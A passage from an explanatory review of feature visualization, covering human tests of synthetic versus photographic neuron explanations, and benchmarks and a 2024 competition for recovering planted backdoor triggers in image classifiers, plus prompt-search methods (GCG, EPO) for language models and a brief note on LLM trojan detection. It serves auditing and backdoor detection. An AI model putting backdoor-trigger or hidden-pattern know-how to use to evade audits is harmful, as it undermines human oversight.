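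Another approach is to train an artificial network to predict a real neuron's responses, then use the network to search for images. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017), in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, did this for 355 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques. They used existing recordings of responses to 270 natural images, each shown 20 times. On images kept out of training, predicted and actual firing rates correlated at 0.56 on average. Because a neuron's response to the same image varies each time, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.85.

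Kindel and colleagues then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the model predicted a chosen firing rate, between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the neuron's measured rates. This resembles sampling an inverse set at several activation levels, but without a generator. For two neurons, the images showed a striped patch and a spot with a contrasting surround, both familiar from earlier research. For two others, they showed textures covering the whole image, which Kindel and colleagues interpret as previously unknown types of response.

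The model predicted all four neurons' responses to natural images well, with correlations of about 0.9. But it was trained on only about 200 images per recording session, and its predictions for synthetic textures could be wrong even if they were accurate for photographs. Kindel and colleagues used other researchers' recordings and did not show the synthetic images to the monkeys. Decades of earlier experiments support the familiar patterns, but the textures are still untested predictions of the model.

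## Do realistic visualizations help people predict what a neuron responds to?

Visualizations with mild realism constraints help people predict how a neuron will respond. But in direct comparisons, photographs that strongly activate the same neuron helped at least as much, and usually more. Newer constraints have done better than older ones, although the studies that tested them did not compare them with photographs. None of these studies tested a generator against a weaker constraint on the same neurons, so it is unclear whether a generator's extra realism would improve people's predictions.

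### Choosing between two photographs

Someone who understands a neuron should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, turned this idea into a test. They used Inception-V1 and treated a channel's average activation as the neuron. In the full version of the test, each question worked as follows:

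1. The participant saw nine reference images that activated the neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly.
2. Between them were two new ImageNet photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation.
3. The participant chose the photograph that they thought activated the neuron more, and rated their confidence.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The references were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In part of a second experiment, participants saw only one strongly activating image for each neuron. The ± values cover two standard errors, which is roughly a 95% interval:

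| Reference images | Participants in the experiment | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One strong, second experiment | 23 | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Participants did little better than chance without any references, so the synthetic images did contain useful information. But people did better with photographs, and in the first experiment they were also more confident and answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. That experiment had only ten participants, but photographs also did better in the second experiment and in a later replication with crowdworkers.

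Going from one reference image to the full set raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for photographs but by only 8 for synthetic images. One possible reason is that nine synthetic images vary less than nine photographs. Cadena and colleagues tried to solve this problem by rewarding differences between images.

Neither expertise nor the choice of neurons explains the gap. People familiar with neural networks did no better than others, and photographs gave higher accuracy even for neurons that *Feature Visualization* had presented as especially interpretable.

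Borowski and colleagues made these questions easy to measure the best performance people could achieve. A participant can therefore answer correctly while misunderstanding what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs' eyes, but its reference photographs show whole dogs. The two new photographs might show a dog and a truck. Someone who thinks the neuron responds to fur, ears or dogs in general will still choose the dog.

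A generator could benefit from the same leniency. If it adds grass to a picture of a lawn mower, the grass may help people choose the right photograph even if the neuron doesn't respond to grass, because photographs of lawn mowers often contain it. A high score on this test would not show that the generator drew only what the neuron responds to.

### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked participants which of two almost identical images activated a neuron more. Both were copies of a photograph that strongly activated the neuron, each with a single-colour square over a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible.

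This is closer to a causal question because the copies differ only in what the squares cover, so any difference in activation must come from what is covered. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, the participant has to realize that covering the eyes affects its activation more than covering the ears, and knowing only that it responds to dogs isn't enough for that.

The researchers again used Inception-V1 and sampled channels from nine layers. They collected answers from 323 crowdworkers and also took the test themselves. Each crowdworker saw only one kind of reference, and the main analysis included 50 people per kind:

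| Reference images | Crowdworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs and combinations or variants of them | 66 ± 3% to 67 ± 5% |

The abstract gives 68% for synthetic images. Either way, these images improved accuracy by only 7 or 8 percentage points over no references. The gain was small partly because people can often guess which region matters. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time, without any information about the neuron.

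Photographs lost their advantage in this test, but synthetic images did not help people more than photographs did. This is evidence against a common argument for feature visualization, that synthetic images isolate the features that cause a neuron's response while photographs mix them with irrelevant ones. If people could see those features in the synthetic images, they should have predicted the effect of covering those features better than people who saw photographs.

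However, the nearly equal scores don't prove that all the references were equally informative, because the test may not be sensitive enough to separate good references from mediocre ones. When Zimmermann and colleagues blurred each reference photograph except for the patch that mattered most to the neuron, even this strong hint did not noticeably improve accuracy. The researchers who had designed the test scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers. A fixed square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of a typical input, often can't cover exactly the part that matters, and some questions involved only a small difference in activation.

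### More networks and harder questions

The 2020 and 2021 studies tested one 2017 method on one old network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph test with nine networks, 767 neurons and more than 1,900 crowdworkers. The networks ranged from Inception-V1 to much larger and more accurate models, including some trained on 400 million captioned images.

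Photographs gave about 80% accuracy for every network and did better than synthetic images wherever the researchers tested both. The researchers made no synthetic images for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so.

Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made neurons easier to interpret, and neurons in the newest architectures were harder to interpret than those in Inception-V1. With synthetic images, people tended to do worse on networks that classified ImageNet more accurately. The visualization method had been tuned for Inception-V1, which could explain some of this. To reduce that bias, the researchers adjusted the number of search steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, so that the images activated neurons about as strongly in every network.

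One of the networks Zimmermann and colleagues tested was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Searches on such networks produce more recognizable pictures, and people predicted significantly more accurately with synthetic images from this network than with those from a normally trained ResNet-50. But photographs were still far more helpful.

The researchers then made the questions about two networks slightly harder. One was an ordinary ResNet-50 and the other was trained on images with captions. They kept the references but replaced the most extreme query photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. People's accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references and also dropped sharply with photographs.

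A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the neuron more strongly than 99% of photographs do. If people can't recognize such a photograph as strongly activating, they have learned little from the references beyond the very top of the neuron's range. This is a practical version of the problem in Geirhos and colleagues' proofs, where a neuron's extremes don't determine the activations in between.

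Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder questions might be unfair because the neuron responds to something different at lower activations. They concluded that this was unlikely because the distribution of activations had a single smooth peak. But two kinds of images with overlapping activations can also produce a single peak, as human and dog faces might for the face detector described earlier. Reference images from several activation ranges might therefore help with the harder questions, but none of the studies with human participants tried this.

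Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing just the roughly 7,000 neurons of Inception-V1 this way would cost about $25,000, and they released their data so that others could develop automated tests. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* presents one such measure, which makes much larger comparisons possible. But an automated measure that reproduces people's scores on easy questions will also reproduce the limitations of those questions.

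### Do newer constraints do better?

The developers of MACO, which fixes the strength of every frequency, ran their own prediction test on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. In the test, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants saw images from the older Fourier method, images from MACO or no visualizations, and then chose between two query images. Some of the MACO images had a mask that hid the regions that mattered least during the search. Participants were significantly more likely to answer correctly with MACO than with the Fourier method, with or without the mask. They found the vision transformer harder to interpret than the convolutional networks.

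MACO's success suggests that a stronger realism constraint can improve people's predictions as well as how the pictures look. The comparison did not include photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO's images help people as much as photographs do, which Borowski and colleagues had found earlier visualizations did not.

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which matches the activations of real images, in two studies. In the first, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name, rated how well pictures of hidden neurons matched photographs that activated those neurons, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks.

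Only the descriptions required people to identify a picture's content without being told what to look for. The ratings for hidden neurons also gave VITAL an advantage, because it makes its pictures from the same kind of strongly activating photographs that people compared them with. A high rating could mean only that VITAL had copied those photographs well, including any parts the neuron ignores.

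The second study had 42 participants and was a prediction test like the one used for MACO. It covered four class outputs and nine hidden neurons of a ResNet50:

| Method | Accuracy, class outputs | Accuracy, hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |

These differences are small in absolute terms. With 42 people, nine neurons and three methods, each method would have 126 answers for the hidden neurons, and the percentages fit that number exactly. On that count, VITAL had 120 correct answers, MACO 112 and the Fourier method 110. If all the answers were independent, a gap as large as VITAL's lead over MACO would occur by chance about 6% of the time. They weren't fully independent, because each person answered several questions about the same few neurons.

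The study also didn't test people with photographs or without references, so we can't tell how much the visualizations contributed to the scores of 87% to 95%. In the 2021 experiment, people scored 60% with no references, and easier questions in this study could have raised that baseline considerably. The Fourier method's higher score here (87%, compared with 67% in 2021) doesn't mean that the method improved, because the networks, neurons and questions were different.

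Neither MACO nor VITAL restricts the search to images from a generator. Fel and colleagues excluded methods with learned image priors from their automated benchmark because such methods would inevitably score better on measures of realism. That is a sensible reason to exclude them from a comparison of realism, but a prediction test could have shown whether the extra realism was useful. The people who compared DEXTER with DiffExplainer were judging two methods that rely on a diffusion model. These studies don't test whether DGN-AM or a diffusion model helps people more than MACO does on the same neurons.

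### Recognizing an image is different from predicting a neuron

A study of ambiguous digits suggests that a stronger constraint can make pictures much easier to recognize. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted images that some people would read as one digit and others as another. They searched for images on the boundary between two classes, such as images to which a classifier assigns equal probability of being a "3" or a "7", or images that two classifiers confidently label differently.

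Wei and colleagues write that images from earlier methods were often unrecognizable and people's answers were nearly random, but they don't give an accuracy figure with this claim. They then used a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits to keep the images realistic. In the main experiment, they analysed answers from 246 people to 19,943 images. For close to 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

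The diffusion model may not fully explain the result, because the researchers also trained another network on human judgments to predict whether people would consider an image a digit. They used this network to guide the search and then discarded images with low scores.

More importantly, the participants only named digits and did not predict how a classifier would respond. The results suggest that predicting the response would have been a different task. For one classifier, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's uncertainty was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after the researchers trained the classifier further on people's answers. The initial correlation may have been low partly because many of the images were selected for high classifier confidence. Still, people can find an image meaningful without responding to it as the network does.

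People can recognize what a visualization shows and still predict the neuron's responses wrongly. For a neuron that responds only to red, for example, a generator might draw a bowl of strawberries. If we showed people that picture and asked whether the neuron would respond more to a photograph of a red fire engine or one of unripe green strawberries, many would choose the strawberries and be wrong. A plain red square would lead most people to the right answer, even though it shows no recognizable object.

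Ratings of how clear or intuitive a picture looks have the same weakness. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found the synthetic images, and the answers varied widely but were neutral on average. The same participants predicted activations well above chance. The researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly and could not explain how the participants had done it.

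### Are photographs the right standard?

Photographs have an advantage in the two-photograph test because the questions also use photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to predict how a neuron behaves on natural inputs. This is convincing if the goal is to understand a network's ordinary behaviour, but less convincing for an auditor worried about unusual or malicious inputs.

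Photographs also contain a lot that the neuron ignores, and some features almost always appear together, such as dogs' eyes and dogs' faces. A neuron that responds only to the eyes, one that responds only to the shape of the face, and one that responds to both could all have the same top photographs. In principle, a synthetic image could separate them by showing eyes with no face. There was no sign in the covering test that people benefited from this with the 2017 method, but a better method might make the difference visible. A generator that had learned to draw eyes only on faces would be unlikely to help.

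People who see photographs also tend to agree with each other more. In the covering test, Zimmermann and colleagues found that participants' answers were relatively inconsistent with one another when the references were synthetic, and suggest that people use familiar images more consistently. But if every reference photograph contains the same irrelevant object, people may agree on the wrong explanation.

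Finally, the top photographs depend on the collection they come from. Borowski and colleagues used ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to a pattern that occurs in one of every 100,000 photographs. The chance that a random collection of 50,000 contains no example is (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000, or about 61%. Without an example, the nine reference photographs would show whatever the neuron responds to next most strongly, and people might get a clear but incomplete idea of what it detects. The prediction test would not reveal this gap, because its questions use photographs from the same collection.

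## Can a realism constraint hide what a network responds to?

A realism constraint can hide a real sensitivity, because the search cannot return a pattern that the constraint excludes. In a benchmark with twelve planted triggers, methods based on an image generator revealed ordinary objects such as forks and sandwiches well. A search that used no photographs was better at revealing a green star pasted into the image. No method reliably revealed a texture spread over the whole image.

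### A neuron that responds to a dog face and a grid

Suppose a neuron responds to dog faces and also to a faint grid of alternating light and dark pixels, which might come from a scanner, a camera sensor or a watermark. Let d be the strength of the dog face in an image and g the strength of the grid, with both patterns scaled to length 1. The activation is

a = d + 3g.

A pixel search that starts from plain grey follows the gradient, so it adds three times as much grid as dog face.

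A smoothness penalty subtracts a multiple λ of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In the grid, each pixel differs from the one to its right and the one below by twice its own value, so the squared differences add up to about 8g². A dog face consists mostly of broad shapes, so suppose its total is only 0.1d². The search now maximizes

d + 3g − λ(0.1d² + 8g²).

The best image has d = 5/λ and g ≈ 0.19/λ, so the grid is less than 4% as strong as the dog face. A generator that has learned only from photographs without the grid may be unable to draw it at all. If we scale all three results to the same overall strength of 10, they compare as follows:

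| Search | Dog face | Grid | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no constraint | 3.2 | 9.5 | 31.6 |
| Smoothness penalty | 10.0 | 0.4 | 11.1 |
| Photographic generator | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

We might conclude from the first image that the neuron responds to noise, but we would probably call it a dog detector from the other two. Each image leaves out or obscures half of what the neuron responds to.

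If the network never receives images containing the grid, the generator's picture is a good guide to the neuron's ordinary behaviour, even though the grid is missing from it. But if one brand of scanner adds a grid of strength 2 to every image, the activation rises by 6, as much as it would for a dog face of strength 6. A generator trained on images from other scanners would not reveal this effect.

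The pixel search reaches an activation of 31.6 and the generator only 10, so the neuron must respond to something missing from the generator's images. The gap is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the missing part is a meaningful pattern, because noise specific to one network can produce the same gap.

### Testing the methods with planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared visualization methods on a ResNet50 with 12 planted triggers, each of which makes the network give a particular wrong label. Security researchers call such flaws trojans or backdoors. There were four triggers of each kind:

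- Patches are small pictures inserted into a photograph: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry.
- Styles change the texture of the whole image to resemble a jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain.
- Natural objects are a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut that already appears in the photograph.

The researchers then tried to recover the triggers with nine methods, none of which needs photographs that contain the trigger:

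- TABOR, a tool for detecting backdoors, searches for a small change that produces the wrong label.
- Fourier visualization is the method from *Feature Visualization*. The researchers applied it both to the class output and to the ten hidden neurons that most increased that output.
- Coordinate-network visualization computes colours from pixel positions, as Nguyen and colleagues did for their regular fooling images. The researchers applied it to the same outputs and hidden neurons.
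- Adversarial patches come from a pixel search for a patch that works in many photographs, at random positions and under random transformations.
- Two methods use BigGAN, a generator of realistic images, to draw the patch. One adjusts the generator's internal activations and the other retrains the generator.
- SNAFUE starts with patches drawn by a generator, then looks for real image patches that produce similar activations in the network.

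For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods. This table averages Casper and colleagues' results over the four triggers of each kind:

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
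| Fourier, hidden neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, class output | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Coordinate network, hidden neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Coordinate network, class output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator, adjusted activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator, retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
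| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The researchers also gave the multiple-choice questions to CLIP, which compared each picture with the options. Its average confidence in the correct answer was at most 21% for every method, so it was a poor substitute for people.

### Which triggers did realism reveal?

Realism helped most when the trigger was a natural object. On these triggers, the generator methods and SNAFUE averaged 71% to 80%, compared with 45% for the best other method. Trigger strength does not explain this advantage, since natural objects produced the intended wrong label only 31% to 43% of the time, whereas patches and styles did so at least 82% of the time.

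For patches, the coordinate network did better than any method that relied on realistic images. The clearest case is the green star, which 73% of people identified from the coordinate network's pictures and 63% from adversarial patches, but only 37% and 16% from the two generator methods' pictures and 4% from SNAFUE's. A flat green star is easy to compute from coordinates and unlike most photographs.

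However, four patches are too few to measure precisely how much a realism constraint hides. The two generator methods both use BigGAN, yet 93% of people recognized the clownfish with one and only 10% with the other. For the strawberry, the figures were 10% and 69%. How a method searches can evidently matter as much as the constraint. The Fourier method also did badly on every kind of trigger, so a weaker constraint doesn't necessarily make it easier to find artificial patterns.

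Nearly every method failed on the style triggers. With the coordinate network, nobody chose the right answer for elephant skin or wood grain, although guessing would have been right about 12% of the time. The pictures must therefore have led people to wrong answers. TABOR's 27% is higher, but its pictures essentially looked like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that people who had to choose picked an option whose colours or texture happened to match.

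Using all nine methods raised the overall score by only two percentage points over the best single method, too little to rule out chance. Extra pictures can also distract, since the score for the green star fell from 73% with the coordinate network alone to 55% with all nine methods. But for every patch and natural object, at least one method led 69% or more of people to the right answer. The best method varied, though, so an auditor would not know in advance which one to trust.

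The results for hidden neurons are also discouraging for attempts to understand a network one neuron at a time. Pictures of the ten relevant hidden neurons were less helpful than pictures of the class output when made with the coordinate network, and no more helpful when made with the Fourier method. One plausible reason is that these neurons respond to many things besides the trigger.

The trigger can be hard to find even with photographs that contain it. Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods that highlight the pixels responsible for a network's answer, using images with the patches already in them. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the patch. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect, was consistently better.

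### The 2024 competition

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report on a contest to beat the 49% record on the same 12 triggers. Entrants could also try to identify four secret triggers, all natural objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the official results page, these were the rankings and scores:

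| Entry | How it works | Rank on the 12 triggers | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Retrains a generator to draw patches | 1 (new record) | 4 |
| FEUD | Refines a patch with a diffusion model | 2 | 3 |
| TextCAVs | Ranks words by their effect on the class output | 3 | 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Searches pixels with weak constraints | 4 | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Looks for similar real patches | not entered | 1 |

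A generator won the main contest, but Prototype Generation found three of the secret objects using only random transformations and light penalties on fine detail. Its developers, Tagade and Rumbelow, accept that stronger constraints might make features easier to recognize, but they kept theirs weak to avoid adding sensible-looking details that the network hadn't learned. They also found that maximizing the class output tended to hide triggers behind the stronger natural features of the class. This problem results from searching for a maximum, so removing the realism constraint would not fix it.

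The two entries that found all four secret objects had another advantage because both compared the altered network with an ordinary one. TextCAVs, for example, estimates how strongly a class output responds to thousands of possible words, then lists those that affect the altered network more than a normal ImageNet network. This removes the legitimate features of the class. An auditor with only the suspicious network could not make this comparison. Entrants could also use any means to guess the secret objects, so their scores depend partly on their own skill.

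FEUD shows how a realism constraint can replace a trigger with something plausible. It finds a patch by gradient descent, uses a captioning tool to describe it, and then uses a diffusion model to turn the patch and caption into a more realistic picture. The competition report by Casper and colleagues rates FEUD's pictures as the most realistic of the four featured entries. The captions Moore and Shriver published for their method correctly mention the fork and the donuts, and describe the sandwich as a hamburger. But the captions for all four style triggers describe unrelated scenes, such as a dog on grass for the jaguar texture, a plate of food with a banana for elephant skin, and birds on a branch for wood grain.

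The first two captions may have come from the wrong labels that the triggers cause, "vizsla" (a breed of dog) and "ice cream". FEUD penalizes resemblance to the target class, but the penalty may not have been strong enough. A person reading these captions would have no reason to suspect a texture.

According to the competition report, current methods can reveal patches and natural objects but not styles. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this comparison for image synthesis. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a 2025 competition connected with the European Space Agency in which participants had to identify hidden triggers, but in networks that forecast time series. It also lists the US government's TrojAI programme, which set 27 tasks between 2020 and 2024 covering image classifiers and many other models. Those tasks were about detecting and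 removing backdoors, not whether a synthetic picture helps a person name the trigger.

### Do planted triggers resemble flaws that arise by themselves?

Because researchers know which triggers they planted, they can tell whether a picture has revealed a cause of the network's behaviour or merely looks convincing. The prediction tests with photographs could not always distinguish the two. Like many real flaws, planted triggers may not appear in an ordinary test set. The natural-object triggers are also similar to associations that networks learn by themselves. Casper and colleagues compare their network's link between forks and cicadas to the link between forks and food that any network would learn from ImageNet.

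The benchmark is easier than a real investigation in several ways. The researchers point out that training tends to create a strong link between a planted trigger and its label. They also searched for each trigger using the class it affected, whereas an auditor might have to examine all 1,000 classes without knowing which pictures to suspect. Participants then picked the answer from eight options instead of describing it unaided.

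The scoring can also be too harsh. If a search for "bullfrog" returns an unplanted pattern that makes the network answer "bullfrog", the benchmark counts it as a failure. This is a practical problem in language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that searches find unintended triggers that are hard to distinguish from the planted ones.

The choice of triggers is the most serious limitation for the question of realism. The researchers deliberately chose objects and textures that most people would recognize, because they were testing tools for human oversight. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* therefore tells entrants to expect highly regularized pictures to be useful. This means the benchmark favours realism constraints and includes nothing like the faint grid. If generators have trouble even with a green star, they could well do worse on less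 visible patterns.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Realistic synthesis has also revealed flaws that arose in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 and found that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope could make the network classify it as a carton. Young children in pictures of tandem bicycles made it classify the bicycles as tricycles. The researchers attribute both errors to biases in the training photographs, since cats like to sit in boxes and children ride tricycles. Other errors, such as classifying black and white birds as killer whales or red and orange cars as fiddler crabs, seem to come from how the network represents images.

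To confirm each flaw, the researchers inserted real image patches at random positions in 50 validation photographs and compared the network's answers with and without them. They tested ten patches for each of 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. Of these 50,000 patches, 6.9% produced the intended error in at least half of the photographs. That share is substantial, because patches cut from photographs of the target class succeeded only 10.4% of the time. The rates may be somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best patches using validation photographs of the same classes, but they selected the comparison patches at the same ratio.

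This test is stronger than looking at synthetic pictures because the effect persists without the generator. But a cat pasted over an envelope is still an unusual image. Augustin and colleagues confirmed their "wooden spoon" error more convincingly by reproducing it with unaltered photographs.

Synthetic patches often don't lead to a natural equivalent. In 100 attempts to make the network classify pictures of clothing as vehicles or traffic signs, the generator's patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 real patches did. The generator's patches may have contained subtle patterns that real objects lack, or SNAFUE may have failed to find the right objects. Even when the researchers added the four planted patches from their benchmark to its candidates, SNAFUE returned the correct one among its top ten results in only two of the four cases.

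Even a coherent set of real patches can leave it unclear what the network responds to. For one pair of dog breeds, several patches shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and nobody could tell by looking which of these mattered. Covering or replacing one feature at a time would help to separate their effects.

Datasets with known spurious cues are a compromise between planted and natural flaws. Carnemolla and colleagues evaluate DEXTER on Waterbirds, where the type of bird correlates with a land or water background. We can confirm that a classifier relies on the background by checking whether it makes more mistakes on real photographs with the less common combinations of bird and background. DEXTER is well suited to cues like these because a few words can describe them. But a language model writes DEXTER's final explanation from captions of the generated pictures,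 so a texture that survived the diffusion model could still be lost in the captions.

### Choosing a constraint for the question

To find out how a neuron behaves on ordinary data, it makes sense to start with photographs that activate it, then use a generator to suggest combinations missing from the collection. The generator should be trained on images like those the network will receive, including any marks left by the same cameras or scanners. Comparing real photographs with and without a suggested feature can then show whether that feature matters. In the dog-and-grid example, this method would identify the dog face, and it would also reveal the grid if the images contained it and the generator could draw it.

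If the aim is instead to find any input that could change the neuron's activation, for instance because an attacker may choose the inputs, a generator's failure to draw a pattern is no evidence that the neuron ignores it. The investigation should therefore include a pixel search without a realism constraint, even though much of the result may be noise specific to that network. If an attacker can only place objects in front of a camera, a search for patches that work at random positions and sizes better reflects the real risk.

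Searches with different constraints can help narrow down what the pixel search found. If a smoothness penalty greatly reduces the activation, fine detail is a likely cause. If a coordinate network reaches a high activation and a photographic generator does not, the neuron may respond to a regular artificial shape. Adding the suspected pattern to ordinary photographs at several strengths can then test the explanation.

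## Does the same problem arise with text and language models?

Largely the same problem arises with text. An unconstrained search for text that activates a neuron in a language model usually returns a string of unrelated tokens (the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that the model processes). These strings are often easier to interpret than noisy images, because the words that activate the neuron remain readable. Requiring fluent text makes the results look more like ordinary language but tends to lower the activation. In a small study that tested this directly, a fluency penalty did not make the results easier to interpret.

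### Why the gradient can only suggest swaps

A search can change a pixel by a hundredth of its range, but text has no such small steps because each position in a prompt holds a whole token, such as "dog" or "cat". A reader can also see almost every change to the text, so text has no close counterpart to a photograph with an invisible adversarial pattern.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a search could adjust those numbers like pixels. But the result usually lies between real tokens, and Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, note that replacing it with the nearest real token can leave a low activation. Most methods therefore use the gradient only to suggest swaps. If g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position, then swapping a token with embedding e for one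 with embedding e′ should change the activation by about

g · (e′ − e).

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every possible swap. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used method, tries a random selection of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

The estimate would be exact for a linear neuron, but a swap is a large jump, and the activation can change nonlinearly over it. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the estimates on 50 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Among swaps drawn from the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens, those that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the largest increases were concentrated near the top. The gradient also ranked many useful swaps low, often ones involving punctuation or formatting.

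The outcome of the search also depends on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated it from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation found in a large text collection.

### Trading activation for fluency

Thompson and colleagues measure fluency by cross-entropy, which is low when a language model finds the text predictable:

H(t) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens).

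Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each one. Excerpts of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A cross-entropy of 3.7 means a typical token probability of about 1 in 40. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat a 12-token prompt with a cross-entropy below 6 as reasonably ordinary text.

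Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for the prompt t that maximizes

a(t) − λH(t),

where a is the neuron's activation and λ sets the importance of fluency. Since the best λ differs between neurons, EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to list the 512 most promising replacements at every position.
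3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a token from the list.
4. Run all 256 variants through the model, and keep the best one for each value of λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, which helps the search escape from local maxima.

The resulting curve shows how much activation falls as the text becomes more fluent. For one neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, an open language model, activation rose from 2.59 to 6.71 as cross-entropy rose from 4.4 to 12.0. For a neuron in layer 12, activation rose only from 4.61 to 6.78 as cross-entropy rose from 4.0 to 9.6, so greater fluency reduced its activation less.

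### A neuron that responds to "for example"

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. These are some of the prompts it found:

| Relevant part of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| "(For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") | 9.66 | 7.64 |
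| "example," after a jumble of characters | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The first and last prompts illustrate the trade-off. Of the two, the jumbled prompt scores better on the objective when λ is below about 0.6, and the fluent one scores better when λ is higher. We would draw the same basic conclusion about what the neuron responds to from either prompt.

Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO's prompts with the 64 most strongly activating excerpts from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than any of these excerpts. EPO also found misspellings such as "exmaple" and combinations such as "example f.ie." that would be very hard to find in a text collection. The researchers suggest that the combinations work because the neuron responds to several phrases separately, so these combinations may be informative even though nobody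 would write them.

However, the strongest prompts show only part of the neuron's behaviour. Activations above 5 came almost exclusively from example-related phrases, but many other kinds of text produced activations up to 5. This resembles the image neuron that responded to human faces at one level and dog faces at another. A single run could also be misleading, since the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 between runs. For another neuron, in layer 3, even the strongest prompts had no clear theme, and included numbered lists, words such as "subsystem" and the word "depending".

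Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of real text. They chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and looked for text that moved the model's activations as far as possible along each. EPO beat the scan when it could return any text, but the scan did slightly better when EPO's prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6. Much of EPO's advantage therefore came from unusual text. This result may not hold for individual neurons, because random directions may not correspond to anything the model has learned.

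### Fluent text for sparse-autoencoder features

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested EPO on 205 sparse-autoencoder features from two language models. The features varied in how often they were active, how many different words activated them, and whether they responded to single tokens or whole passages.

The researchers also tried to overcome a weakness of single-token swaps. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone usually produces nonsense, so a search that values fluency may never reach a better word. Two new versions of EPO change several tokens at once:

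- EPO-Assist shows its current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks for natural sentences that might activate the same feature.
- EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, along with a random selection of the others. LLaDA, a diffusion model for text, then rewrites the rest. This happens every 15 rounds.

Graham and colleagues compared each method's strongest text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. They published these results for 102 features of Gemma 2 2B:

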